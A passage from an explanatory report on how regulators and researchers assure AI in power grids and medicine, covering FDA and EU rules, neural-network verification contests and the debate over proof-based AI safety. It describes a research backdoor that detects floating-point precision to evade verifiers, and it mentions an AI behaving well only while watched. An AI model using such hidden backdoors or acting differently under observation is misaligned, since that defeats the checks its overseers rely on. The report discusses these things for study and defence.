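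None of this is mandatory. The Idaho initiative is explicitly voluntary, the Department of Energy offers its platforms as a service, and a power company can buy a model that has never been tested on them. The platforms also focus almost entirely on robustness. The department hopes that Stormbreaker will help users understand "how and why" a model succeeds, but the platform varies the conditions and records the model's behaviour without examining its internal workings.

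### The FDA and narrow models

In the United States, most medical devices that pose more than a low risk need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and software that analyses mammograms counts as a device. This is a legal requirement, the firmest of the four kinds of prerequisite found in military AI. The law requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective or, for many moderate-risk devices, substantial equivalence to one already on the market. It does not explicitly require interpretability or robustness.

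The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends what companies should submit when a device contains AI. It says such a device can be equivalent to one without AI if, among other conditions, both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A neural network could therefore reach the market through comparison with older software whose rules an engineer could read.

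The FDA draft has chapters on validation, performance monitoring and cybersecurity, and an appendix on transparency, but none on interpretability. The FDA wants evidence that a device benefits patients of different races, sexes and ages similarly, and it provides an example of a model card, a short standard summary of a model. Transparency here mainly means giving doctors information about the model, such as how well it performed and on whom, so a radiologist could have all this information without knowing why the model marked a particular spot.

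This approach suits narrow models fairly well. The intended use defines the conditions under which a guarantee applies, and a validation study on enough patients can establish a property with a stated certainty. The approach is weaker once a model is on the market. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes one group's complaint that the draft "encourages, but does not require, post-market monitoring". The American Medical Association was more positive and urged the FDA to finalise the draft.

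In October 2026 the FDA had still not finalised the guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that doing so is among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months, along with drafting guidance on generative AI. Even the final version will not be binding. In the draft, "should" means that the FDA recommends something without requiring it, and companies may satisfy the law in another way.

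The FDA's approach to updates has more force. An updated model is no longer the one the FDA approved, but reviewing every update would be slow. A company can therefore submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Suppose the developer of a mammogram model expects hospitals to buy a new make of scanner. Its plan might say that it will retrain the model on images from that scanner and release the update only if the model still finds at least 90% of cancers in a separate test set. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release that update without another submission, though a change outside the plan may need one.

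The law firm alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Covington, 2026) notes that such plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised them. The plans are consistent with Pan and colleagues' rule that a changed system needs new tests, because the company commits to the tests before it knows the results. They leave little room for a model that changes itself continuously. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, reports that as of November 2024 the FDA had approved no device that used continuous learning.

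### A risk scheme for generative AI

Generative AI models, which produce text, images or other content, fit this system much less well. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. On 18 August the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how it should regulate such devices. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

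*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes rating the risk of each function on two axes. The first axis concerns what the software does and has four steps. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Explains to a patient what asthma is |
| Action-directing | Tells the patient to double the dose of an inhaler |
| Action-taking with professional supervision | Prepares a prescription that a doctor checks |
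| Fully autonomous | Changes the dose itself |

The second axis is how serious the consequences of relying on an incorrect output are, from limited to severe. Lenz compares the scheme to ISO 14971, an international standard for medical device risk management, which considers the probability and severity of harm. As the software becomes more autonomous, people have fewer chances to catch an error before it does harm.

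A device high on both axes would need more evidence, but according to Covington, the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each region of the grid requires or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of medical device. The paper also doesn't settle which functions are medical devices. That may matter more than either axis, because the FDA would not review a function outside the definition, even if it gave patients confident advice.

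Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's worry that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for the usual testing on a representative sample. The main difficulties are that nobody knows before release what patients will ask, and that a clinician may have to judge each answer. If test questions could be drawn at random from real use, 3,000 answers, all correct, would support an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, however many different questions patients could ask. Even a low average error rate would not reveal which kinds of question the device gets wrong.

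The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach inspired by how medicine trains and licenses its staff. Companies would first run benchmarks, which are fixed tests of a device's clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour and ability to generalise. Benchmarks may miss problems with real users and workflows, so clinical confirmation would follow. According to Lenz, the options include testing the device on past patients' data, having clinicians judge its answers, trying it with actors who play patients, and conducting prospective studies. Another option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care but its output does not affect treatment.

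An exam is a reasonable test of a human doctor partly because a doctor who can explain the treatment of a rare heart condition can almost certainly read a dosage label. Abilities do not go together as reliably in general-purpose models, so a high exam score is weaker evidence of how they will handle cases outside the exam. Clinical confirmation is therefore the more valuable half of the proposal, and shadow deployment is especially attractive because its cases come from actual use. However, Lenz notes that the sample size is unsettled and that the paper does not say how a company should set its criteria for passing, which ought to come before any discussion of methods.

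The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Possible checks include repeating the benchmarks periodically and having clinicians review a sample of outputs. RAPS reports that an outside FDA advisory committee had earlier called for a measure of whether a model's accuracy drifts. Lenz is sceptical about the trade because the device centre has offered a similar one in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the harm, since monitoring can limit the damage from small errors that build up slowly but can't prevent the first fatal dose.

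Many of these devices will rely on a model from another company, which can update it at any time. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model, and it wants to know how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates. Model developers could also give the FDA confidential files about their models that device makers could then refer to. These files would help regulators, but submitting them would be voluntary. The paper includes a question about whether AI agents need extra safeguards, but it does not propose a separate framework for them.

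### Disputes in the comments

The paper drew more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, care providers and device companies among the commenters.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but finds no consistent basis for placing a device on them. According to the discussion paper, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The Chamber accepts this but points out that companies learn from it only what doesn't work. It wants objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design devices that fall just on the less demanding side of a line, whatever the real risk.

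The Chamber's demand for examples is reasonable, and examples would help both safety and business. If two reviewers can rate the same device differently, the rating is a poor guide to its risk. The Chamber also asks the FDA to count false alarms as well as missed cases. A device that sent every patient with a headache to hospital would miss no strokes among them, but it would overwhelm emergency departments.

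Tools for patients are more contentious. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains the case for stricter controls, which is that patients have less medical knowledge and so are less likely to notice an error. The Chamber replies that who uses the tool matters less than how its output leads to action. Information for a patient to discuss at the next appointment carries less risk than a recommendation to change medication today. Both points can be right, because a doctor can catch an error that the patient missed, but only if the patient waits for the appointment.

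The Chamber would rather evaluate specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, than "competency", because a general claim of competence suggests human-like ability. Measured results for each task would also help users predict where a device will be reliable and where it won't. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

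Hospitals and doctors are more concerned about who is blamed for errors. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This argument is strongest for errors that a clinician has no practical way to notice. It is weaker for errors caused by local conditions, because only the hospital may know that it has changed its scanners or now treats older patients.

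Some of these disagreements predate the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, argued that the FDA already had enough powers, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its procedures.

### Noticing when a clinical model gets worse

If the FDA does rely more on monitoring, hospitals will need better monitoring than they have now. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research for the US government, says in *PRECISE-AI* that a model's accuracy may decline when patients, clinical routines, scanners or computer systems change. Yet according to ARPA-H, no clinical AI model is regularly tested while in use, and nobody is required to update a model that has declined. The main way to detect a decline is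 the intuition of the doctors who use the model.

Clinicians can't rely on intuition to notice that a model has become less accurate. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year with a model's help, and 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer, so she sees about 30 cancers a year. If the model's miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, it misses six cancers instead of three, and she may learn of some only when the women return with symptoms. No one could reliably distinguish that increase from chance. Across a hospital network with 100 such radiologists, misses would rise from 300 to 600, which would be clear to anyone collecting the results. An outside study of a widely used sepsis model suggests that hospitals have already used models without noticing that they worked poorly.

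PRECISE-AI aims to automate this work. One group will extract patients' true diagnoses from medical records, and another will use those diagnoses to track a model's performance, find the cause of any decline and suggest or make a correction. Others will share data between hospitals, check the programme's results independently and find better ways to tell clinicians how uncertain a model is.

ARPA-H wants the tools to be able to correct models without human oversight. This is the riskiest part of the plan because the corrections depend on accurate diagnoses. If the software records patients with missed cancers as healthy, it could train the model to miss more cancers. An automatic correction would also change an authorised device, so a company would presumably need a change control plan that covers it. Automatic detection is a more modest goal and would be valuable even if no one trusted the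 corrections. ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme also includes supervision of AI agents that help care for heart patients.

There is no agreement on who should be required to do the monitoring. Before the 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how to track the performance of AI devices in use and received more than 100 comments. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. PRECISE-AI is a research programme and does not require hospitals to carry out any tests.

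### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes furthest in requiring robustness and transparency by law. Its requirements cover "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, and AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. A model that can disconnect a line to prevent an overload would probably count as a safety component, but one that only forecasts electricity prices probably would not.

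Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The Act leaves the "appropriate level" to technical standards and the provider's judgement. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. Where appropriate, it must also be protected against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions.

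Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to "interpret" its output and use it appropriately. This could mean that a radiologist must know what a score of 0.8 implies, such as that 80% of similar images turned out to show cancer. It could also mean that she must know why this image scored 0.8. Almost any well-tested model could meet the first requirement with good documentation, but the second could rule out many neural networks. The first reading fits the wording better, since the instructions need to cover a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

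Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. It does not cover critical infrastructure such as the grid, or AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

An independent body assesses a high-risk medical device, while the provider of a grid system can assess its own compliance. A provider that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a large company, the maximum is the higher of the two.

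The duties were due to apply to grid systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, largely because the technical standards were not ready. DARPA's guide describes a similar obstacle in military AI. Most systems on the market before the new dates will not have to meet the duties unless their makers change the design significantly.

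### Which sector asks for what

| | Interpretability | Robustness | Measured performance | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's white paper | Explanations for operators | Human authority to overrule | Validation before use | Advice |
| Mjölnir, Stormbreaker and the Idaho tests | Little | Tests under attack or stress | Comparisons and limits | Voluntary |
| FDA's 2025 draft guidance | Information about the model | Cybersecurity and monitoring | The main evidence | Advice on meeting a binding law |
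| FDA's 2026 discussion paper | Little | Tests of generalisation and monitoring | Benchmarks and clinical confirmation | None |
| EU AI Act | Output that users can interpret | Resistance to errors and attacks | Declared accuracy | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Energy bodies put more weight on explanation and stress tests, while American medical regulators put more on measured performance. This is partly because evidence of performance is easier to collect in medicine. A screening programme handles many separate patients, and a biopsy or later scan usually shows whether the model was right. A grid is a single connected system in which the worst events are rare, so a power company could wait decades for enough storms to calculate a useful failure rate. The company has to create extreme conditions in a test, or rely on an operator who can tell when the model's reasoning no longer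 fits the situation.

Medicine has also long accepted treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without understanding its mechanism, because trials showed that it helped. The comparison supports the use of a mammogram model that nobody can explain, provided that the trials resemble later use. It is less reassuring for a general-purpose model, which, unlike a drug, can change when its supplier updates it and can be given an entirely new task by anyone who types a sentence.

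The energy documents emphasise attackers more than the healthcare documents do, which is unsurprising because hostile states have already attacked power grids. Russian hackers, for example, cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015. AI in hospitals can also be attacked, but the FDA is mainly concerned with whether a device works on ordinary patients.

The documents in both sectors call for, at most, explanations of individual outputs and information about training and testing. None requires anyone to study a model's internal computations before using it. A company can therefore satisfy the FDA today with a well-tested model that nobody understands, and on the weaker reading of Article 13 it will be able to satisfy the EU in 2028.

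## Proofs that a neural network keeps within bounds

None of these regulators requires a proof, although proof is the strongest kind of assurance and researchers can now provide it for many small networks. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so it either has a given property on every input in a specified set or it doesn't. Programs called verifiers try to determine which.

### Local robustness

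Most work on verification concerns local robustness, which means that small changes to an input never change the answer. Take a classifier f, an input x and a distance ε. The classifier is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the class that the network assigns to x. Researchers usually measure distance by the largest change to any single input value. With ε = 1/255, every pixel of an ordinary digital image can become one brightness level lighter or darker, in any combination. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so there are 3 to the power of 150,528 such combinations. Nobody could test them all, but a proof can cover them at once.

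A locally robust network can still be wrong, for example by mistaking a tumour for healthy tissue in every image near x. The certificate also applies only near x, and the next patient's mammogram will differ from every earlier one by far more than one brightness level, so a hospital would have to run the verifier again on each new image. If that took a few seconds, it could be worth doing, because a radiologist would learn that a little scanner noise wouldn't change the network's reading.

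*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the standard definitions of soundness and completeness for verifiers. A verifier is sound if every network it declares robust is robust. It is complete if it certifies every robust network, so it always reaches a decision if given enough time. An incomplete verifier may fail to certify a robust network, but it is usually much faster. The difference is smaller in practice, because a complete verifier can also run out of time before deciding.

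### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest incomplete method tracks the smallest and largest values that each part of the network can take. For example, suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. It has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3, and the network is safe if y is always positive.

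| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 |
| h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 |
| y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3 | 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1 | 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7 |

The lower bound is negative, so the method can't certify the network, even though the network is safe. Both neurons always receive positive inputs, so ReLU changes nothing and y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2x₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The interval method fails because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which can't occur together because the first needs x₁ = 0.9 and the second needs x₁ = 1.1.

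A verifier can fix this in two ways. It can carry formulas through the network instead of numbers, so that x₁ cancels, as it did by hand. It can also split the problem into pieces, here by cutting the range of x₁ into four equal parts. When x₁ is between 0.9 and 0.95, both neurons lie between 0.8 and 1.05, so y is at least 0.8 − 1.05 + 0.3 = 0.05. The other three parts give the same bound, which proves that y is always positive.

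Cutting up the inputs produces too many pieces to check when a network has many inputs. Cutting each input into four parts makes 1,024 pieces for five inputs, but about 10⁴⁷² for the 784 pixels in a small picture of a digit. For larger networks, verifiers therefore usually split on neurons, treating on and off as separate cases. Only neurons that could be either on or off need splitting, and neither neuron in the small example does. The best current verifiers combine the two repairs and run on graphics processors.

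Albarghouthi writes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that bounding methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice. He also describes a theoretical result that every network can be closely imitated by another for which plain intervals are good enough. The second network would probably be exponentially large, so the result is of little use to engineers.

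The lost precision can also compound when a network feeds its own state back into itself at every step, as some models that read text or sensor data do. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example with a state of two numbers. The true state never grows beyond about 4.7 times the largest disturbance to the input, but after 50 steps the interval bound is more than 20,000 times that disturbance. Some newer designs, including Mamba, avoid this particular loss. For small models with such designs, Xie and Alanwar derived certificates that hold however many times a passage of text repeats.

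### Why no verifier is fast on every network

In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who built an early verifier called Reluplex, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of difficult search problems. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but no known method always finds a counterexample quickly when one exists, and most computer scientists believe no such method is possible.

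The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to satisfy many conditions of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" at once. If the inputs a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per condition, and a few more to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the network can reach a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

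The theorem concerns the worst case, and the networks people build may be easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest that included 100 of these puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the 13 verifiers solved them all. But if most computer scientists are right, the theorem means that no verifier can be guaranteed to finish in reasonable time on every network.

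### What verifiers have proved

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. The contest grew to 11 teams and 24 sets in 2026. That year's winner, a verifier called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%), with proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. The table gives its results on six of the sets.

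| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Stability of a drone's controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
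| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks advise which way to turn, based on five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. One property to verify is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers a wide range of distances and speeds, so it is much closer to what a pilot or regulator cares about than local robustness is. When researchers first tried to verify such properties, some problems took days and others never finished. Three verifiers can now settle all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each. Each of the 47 counterexamples gives an exact situation in which a network violates a property, so engineers can correct the network or restrict its use before it flies.

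The power-flow networks predict how a grid should set its generators to meet demand. Each problem is to determine whether a small shift in demand from a known pattern could make the prediction badly violate a physical or engineering limit, such as the capacity of a line or the voltage at a node. Proving that it couldn't is useful, but the shifts in these problems don't exactly match physical laws. Because the limits were also adjusted so that a quick attack would find no counterexample, the result of 62 proofs out of 69 can't be used to estimate how often such networks are safe.

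VGG16, a leading image classifier in 2014, was the largest network in the contest, with 138 million parameters. The 18 proofs concern changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, and the contest allowed about 20 minutes for each. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers have fewer than a thousandth as many parameters, but they use attention, which language models also use, and its arithmetic is harder to bound. Even after their creators cut them to two or three layers, the winner left 77 of the 200 problems undecided.

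The changes a certificate covers can be minute. In one set of 100 problems, the verifier has to show that an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of them. This is a mathematical achievement, but a robot on a hospital floor vibrates by much more.

Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one trained on small photographs that classifies 83.5% of them correctly and is provably robust to changes of 2/255 on 66% of them. For changes of 8/255, the corresponding figures for a similar network are 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on the same photographs. A hospital would give up correct readings on ordinary patients for protection against changes that may never occur. A drone operator facing someone who deliberately alters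 images might accept lower accuracy, but probably not as low as 57%.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for much larger networks because it uses only their outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this combined system, not to the original network.

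Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the most common answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half. No change to the input smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the combined answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

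The formula assumes the worst case. If the network classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a scan as "healthy", the other 1% could lie in any direction from the scan. An attacker would benefit most if they all lay beyond a flat boundary on one side. A flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the noise is 2.33 standard deviations from the scan, a distance of 1.16. Until the attacker has moved the scan that far, more than half of its noisy copies still fall on the "healthy" side.

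Here distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 lets an attacker turn one value from black to white. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values of a colour image can change each by only 0.003, less than one brightness level.

This certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, because nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network and the system has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. By the rule of three, if 300 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. The trials here are independent and come from the right distribution, because the system generates the noise itself. But at 95% confidence it may overestimate p for as many as one image in 20, so researchers usually require 99.9%, which takes nearly 700 copies that all agree. Larger samples do little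 to extend the radius. If 3,000 copies all agree, the lower bound on p rises to 0.999 at 95% confidence, but R rises only to about 1.55.

The method therefore combines a proof with a statistical bound, and it needs hundreds of times as much computation for each answer. The noise is a bigger problem in medicine. With σ = 0.5, it typically changes each pixel by half the range from black to white, which would hide the specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer. A hospital could use less noise, but the guaranteed radius would shrink in proportion.

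### Proofs about the wrong network

Verifiers usually analyse a network as if it computed with exact numbers, but real computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216. In the 64-bit format it gives 1. The order also matters, because 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1 in either format. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware, software and number of images processed together.

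Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added neurons that use sums like these to detect the computing environment and switch on a backdoor. One version read 98% of digits correctly on a 64-bit system but almost none on a 32-bit one. They then tested the altered networks on ten verifier set-ups, all of which should have refused to certify them. All ten missed the backdoor that detected precision. They also missed the best hidden of three backdoors that detected the order of addition, although it did not switch on in any of the eight environments tested.

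To exploit this, someone has to tamper with the network before the buyer gets it. That is a serious threat to armed forces that buy through long supply chains, but a smaller one to a power company that trains its own forecaster. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding shifts the output only slightly, so it matters mainly for inputs that come close to violating the property. A verifier can allow for this by proving, for example, that y stays above 0.01 rather than just above 0, but this margin doesn't protect against a planted backdoor.

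Szász and colleagues point to two remedies. One is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error. The other is to run the network in an environment that always performs calculations in the same order, and to have the verifier match the environment's order, precision and rounding exactly. They did not build such a verifier. Either remedy is realistic for a small network on a dedicated chip in an aircraft, but a language model spread over many graphics processors would probably lose much of its speed.

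Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their certificates with outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This protects only against the verifier's own rounding errors. They state that their certificates still describe the exact mathematical network, not the 32-bit one that someone would deploy.

### Mistakes by the verifiers

Verifiers also have bugs, like other programs. These are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most hard verification problems. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) therefore constructed problems whose answers they knew in advance. Some of their networks contain pairs of neurons that can never both be off. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately doesn't account for this, so it loses precision, as the intervals did in the worked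 example.

Five leading verifiers had ten minutes for each of 225 robust problems in a collection called VeriStress-GT. The answers to 22 of these problems had been checked only numerically.

| Verifier | Certified | Wrongly called not robust | Ran out of time or undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
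| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The eight wrong answers in the table err on the side of caution, since they would lead someone to reject a safe network. The researchers attribute many of them to numerical tolerances. On separate problems where the network was not robust, they found a more dangerous bug in one popular verifier. When checking whether any of several incorrect outputs could win, it might find that one could but the last could not, then report only the last result and declare the network safe. The developers have since fixed the bug.

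Similar trouble appeared in the 2026 contest, where eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and NeuralSAT had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months largely by having Claude write the code. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with the winner's 123. This may be a real advance, but it is hard to tell from the contest, because ACT was wrong ten times on other problems and the creators of the vision transformer set had removed the problems with easily found counterexamples.

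The best remedy is for a verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal for the contest. Until then, a regulator who receives a certificate should ask which verifier produced it, and preferably get the same result from a second verifier built by different people.

### Why no certificate covers safe advice

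Proving that a medical chatbot gives safe advice would require a formula for "safe", and there is none. A collision-avoidance rule is a set of inequalities between numbers, but whether "take two more tablets" is safe depends on the patient's kidneys, the other drugs she takes and how she will understand the advice. Most of this information is not in the conversation.

The set of inputs is no easier to define. Making pixels slightly brighter doesn't change a picture's meaning, but adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two questions with the same meaning may share no words. Researchers have tried using a set that covers all the synonyms of each word, but a model's output can change even within this set. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the next word predicted by GPT-2, an early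 language model, 21% of the time. A verifier can't prove that a prediction stays the same when it doesn't, and sometimes the prediction should change, because few synonyms have exactly the same meaning.

A language model also has far more possible outputs than a classifier, which picks one of a few classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so any looseness in the bounds can build up. If the model is an agent, the verifier would also have to bound the replies of its tools. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that current verifiers don't scale to a whole language model. Theirs works on one layer at a time, in models of up to about two billion parameters.

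Some researchers certify only a small filter that screens messages before they reach the chatbot. One set of problems in the 2026 contest involves two such filters, one of them for medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons then assigns them to one of two classes. For each sentence, the researchers drew a box around the numbers for its rewordings, and the verifier had to prove that everything in the box gets the same class or find a counterexample. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Even these tiny filters failed on most of the boxes, although a counterexample may be a combination of numbers that no real sentence produces. The proofs don't cover the model that turns sentences into numbers, or anything the chatbot says once a message has passed the filter.

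### The dispute over proof-based AI safety

Proofs about ordinary software meanwhile take much less human work than they used to. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after finding and patching bugs. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years. A simple program checks every step of the proofs, so readers don't have to trust the AI that wrote them.

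Software verification proves statements about code, but a neural network's behaviour comes from its weights. A programmer writes a function for a purpose and can usually state what it must do or avoid, such as never reading outside its own memory, whereas nobody assigned a purpose to each of a language model's billions of weights. Even an AI that is excellent at writing proofs needs a precise and true statement to prove.

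Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that proof should nevertheless be the foundation of AI safety. They propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within that model. They argue that tests can't rule out rare disasters, especially from an AI capable enough to behave well while people are watching. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it was hard, so people could rely on a powerful AI's work without trusting the AI. The proof might cover only a particular plan that the AI proposes, or the software that decides whether to carry it out, rather than the AI's weights.

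Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof holds only for the model of the world it is based on. He argues that, for the harms that worry people most, nobody can build an accurate enough model or measure the starting conditions well enough. Medicine, for example, relies on trials because nobody can derive a drug's side effects from equations describing the human body.

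Recent progress has weakened a once-strong objection to the advocates' plan, the labour of writing proofs, but it does not answer Dickson's argument. The drone controller in the 2026 contest is a small example. Its certificate covers stability over time, which is what an operator wants, but the verifier worked with a small neural network that approximates the drone's physics in two dimensions. The proof does not cover gusts of wind that this network does not model.

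The usefulness of a proof depends on how good the available model of the grid or patient is. Engineers have reliable equations for how power flows through a grid. A company could let an AI propose which lines to switch, and use verified software to reject any proposal that would overload a line according to those equations. The proof would still depend on accurate meters, which the company can check. In a clinic, verified software could enforce a maximum dose of insulin, but it could not establish that a dose below the maximum was right for a patient who had skipped lunch without mentioning it.

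## What can be promised when conditions change

Nobody has equations for how next winter's patients will differ from last winter's, or for how people will use electricity once half of them own electric cars. Without a model good enough to support proofs, hospitals and power companies rely on statistical bounds, which hold only while new cases resemble those in the trials. When new cases differ, which is called distribution shift, some of these bounds still hold in a weaker form. How much can still be guaranteed depends on what has changed and on what people know about the change.

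### Three kinds of shift

Let X be a model's input, such as a patient's vital signs, and Y the right answer, such as whether the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y ∣ X) how often each answer is right for a given input. There are two ways to write the joint distribution of inputs and answers:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y ∣ X) = P(Y) P(X ∣ Y).

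Statisticians classify shifts by which of these parts changes.

| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | In a clinic | On a grid |
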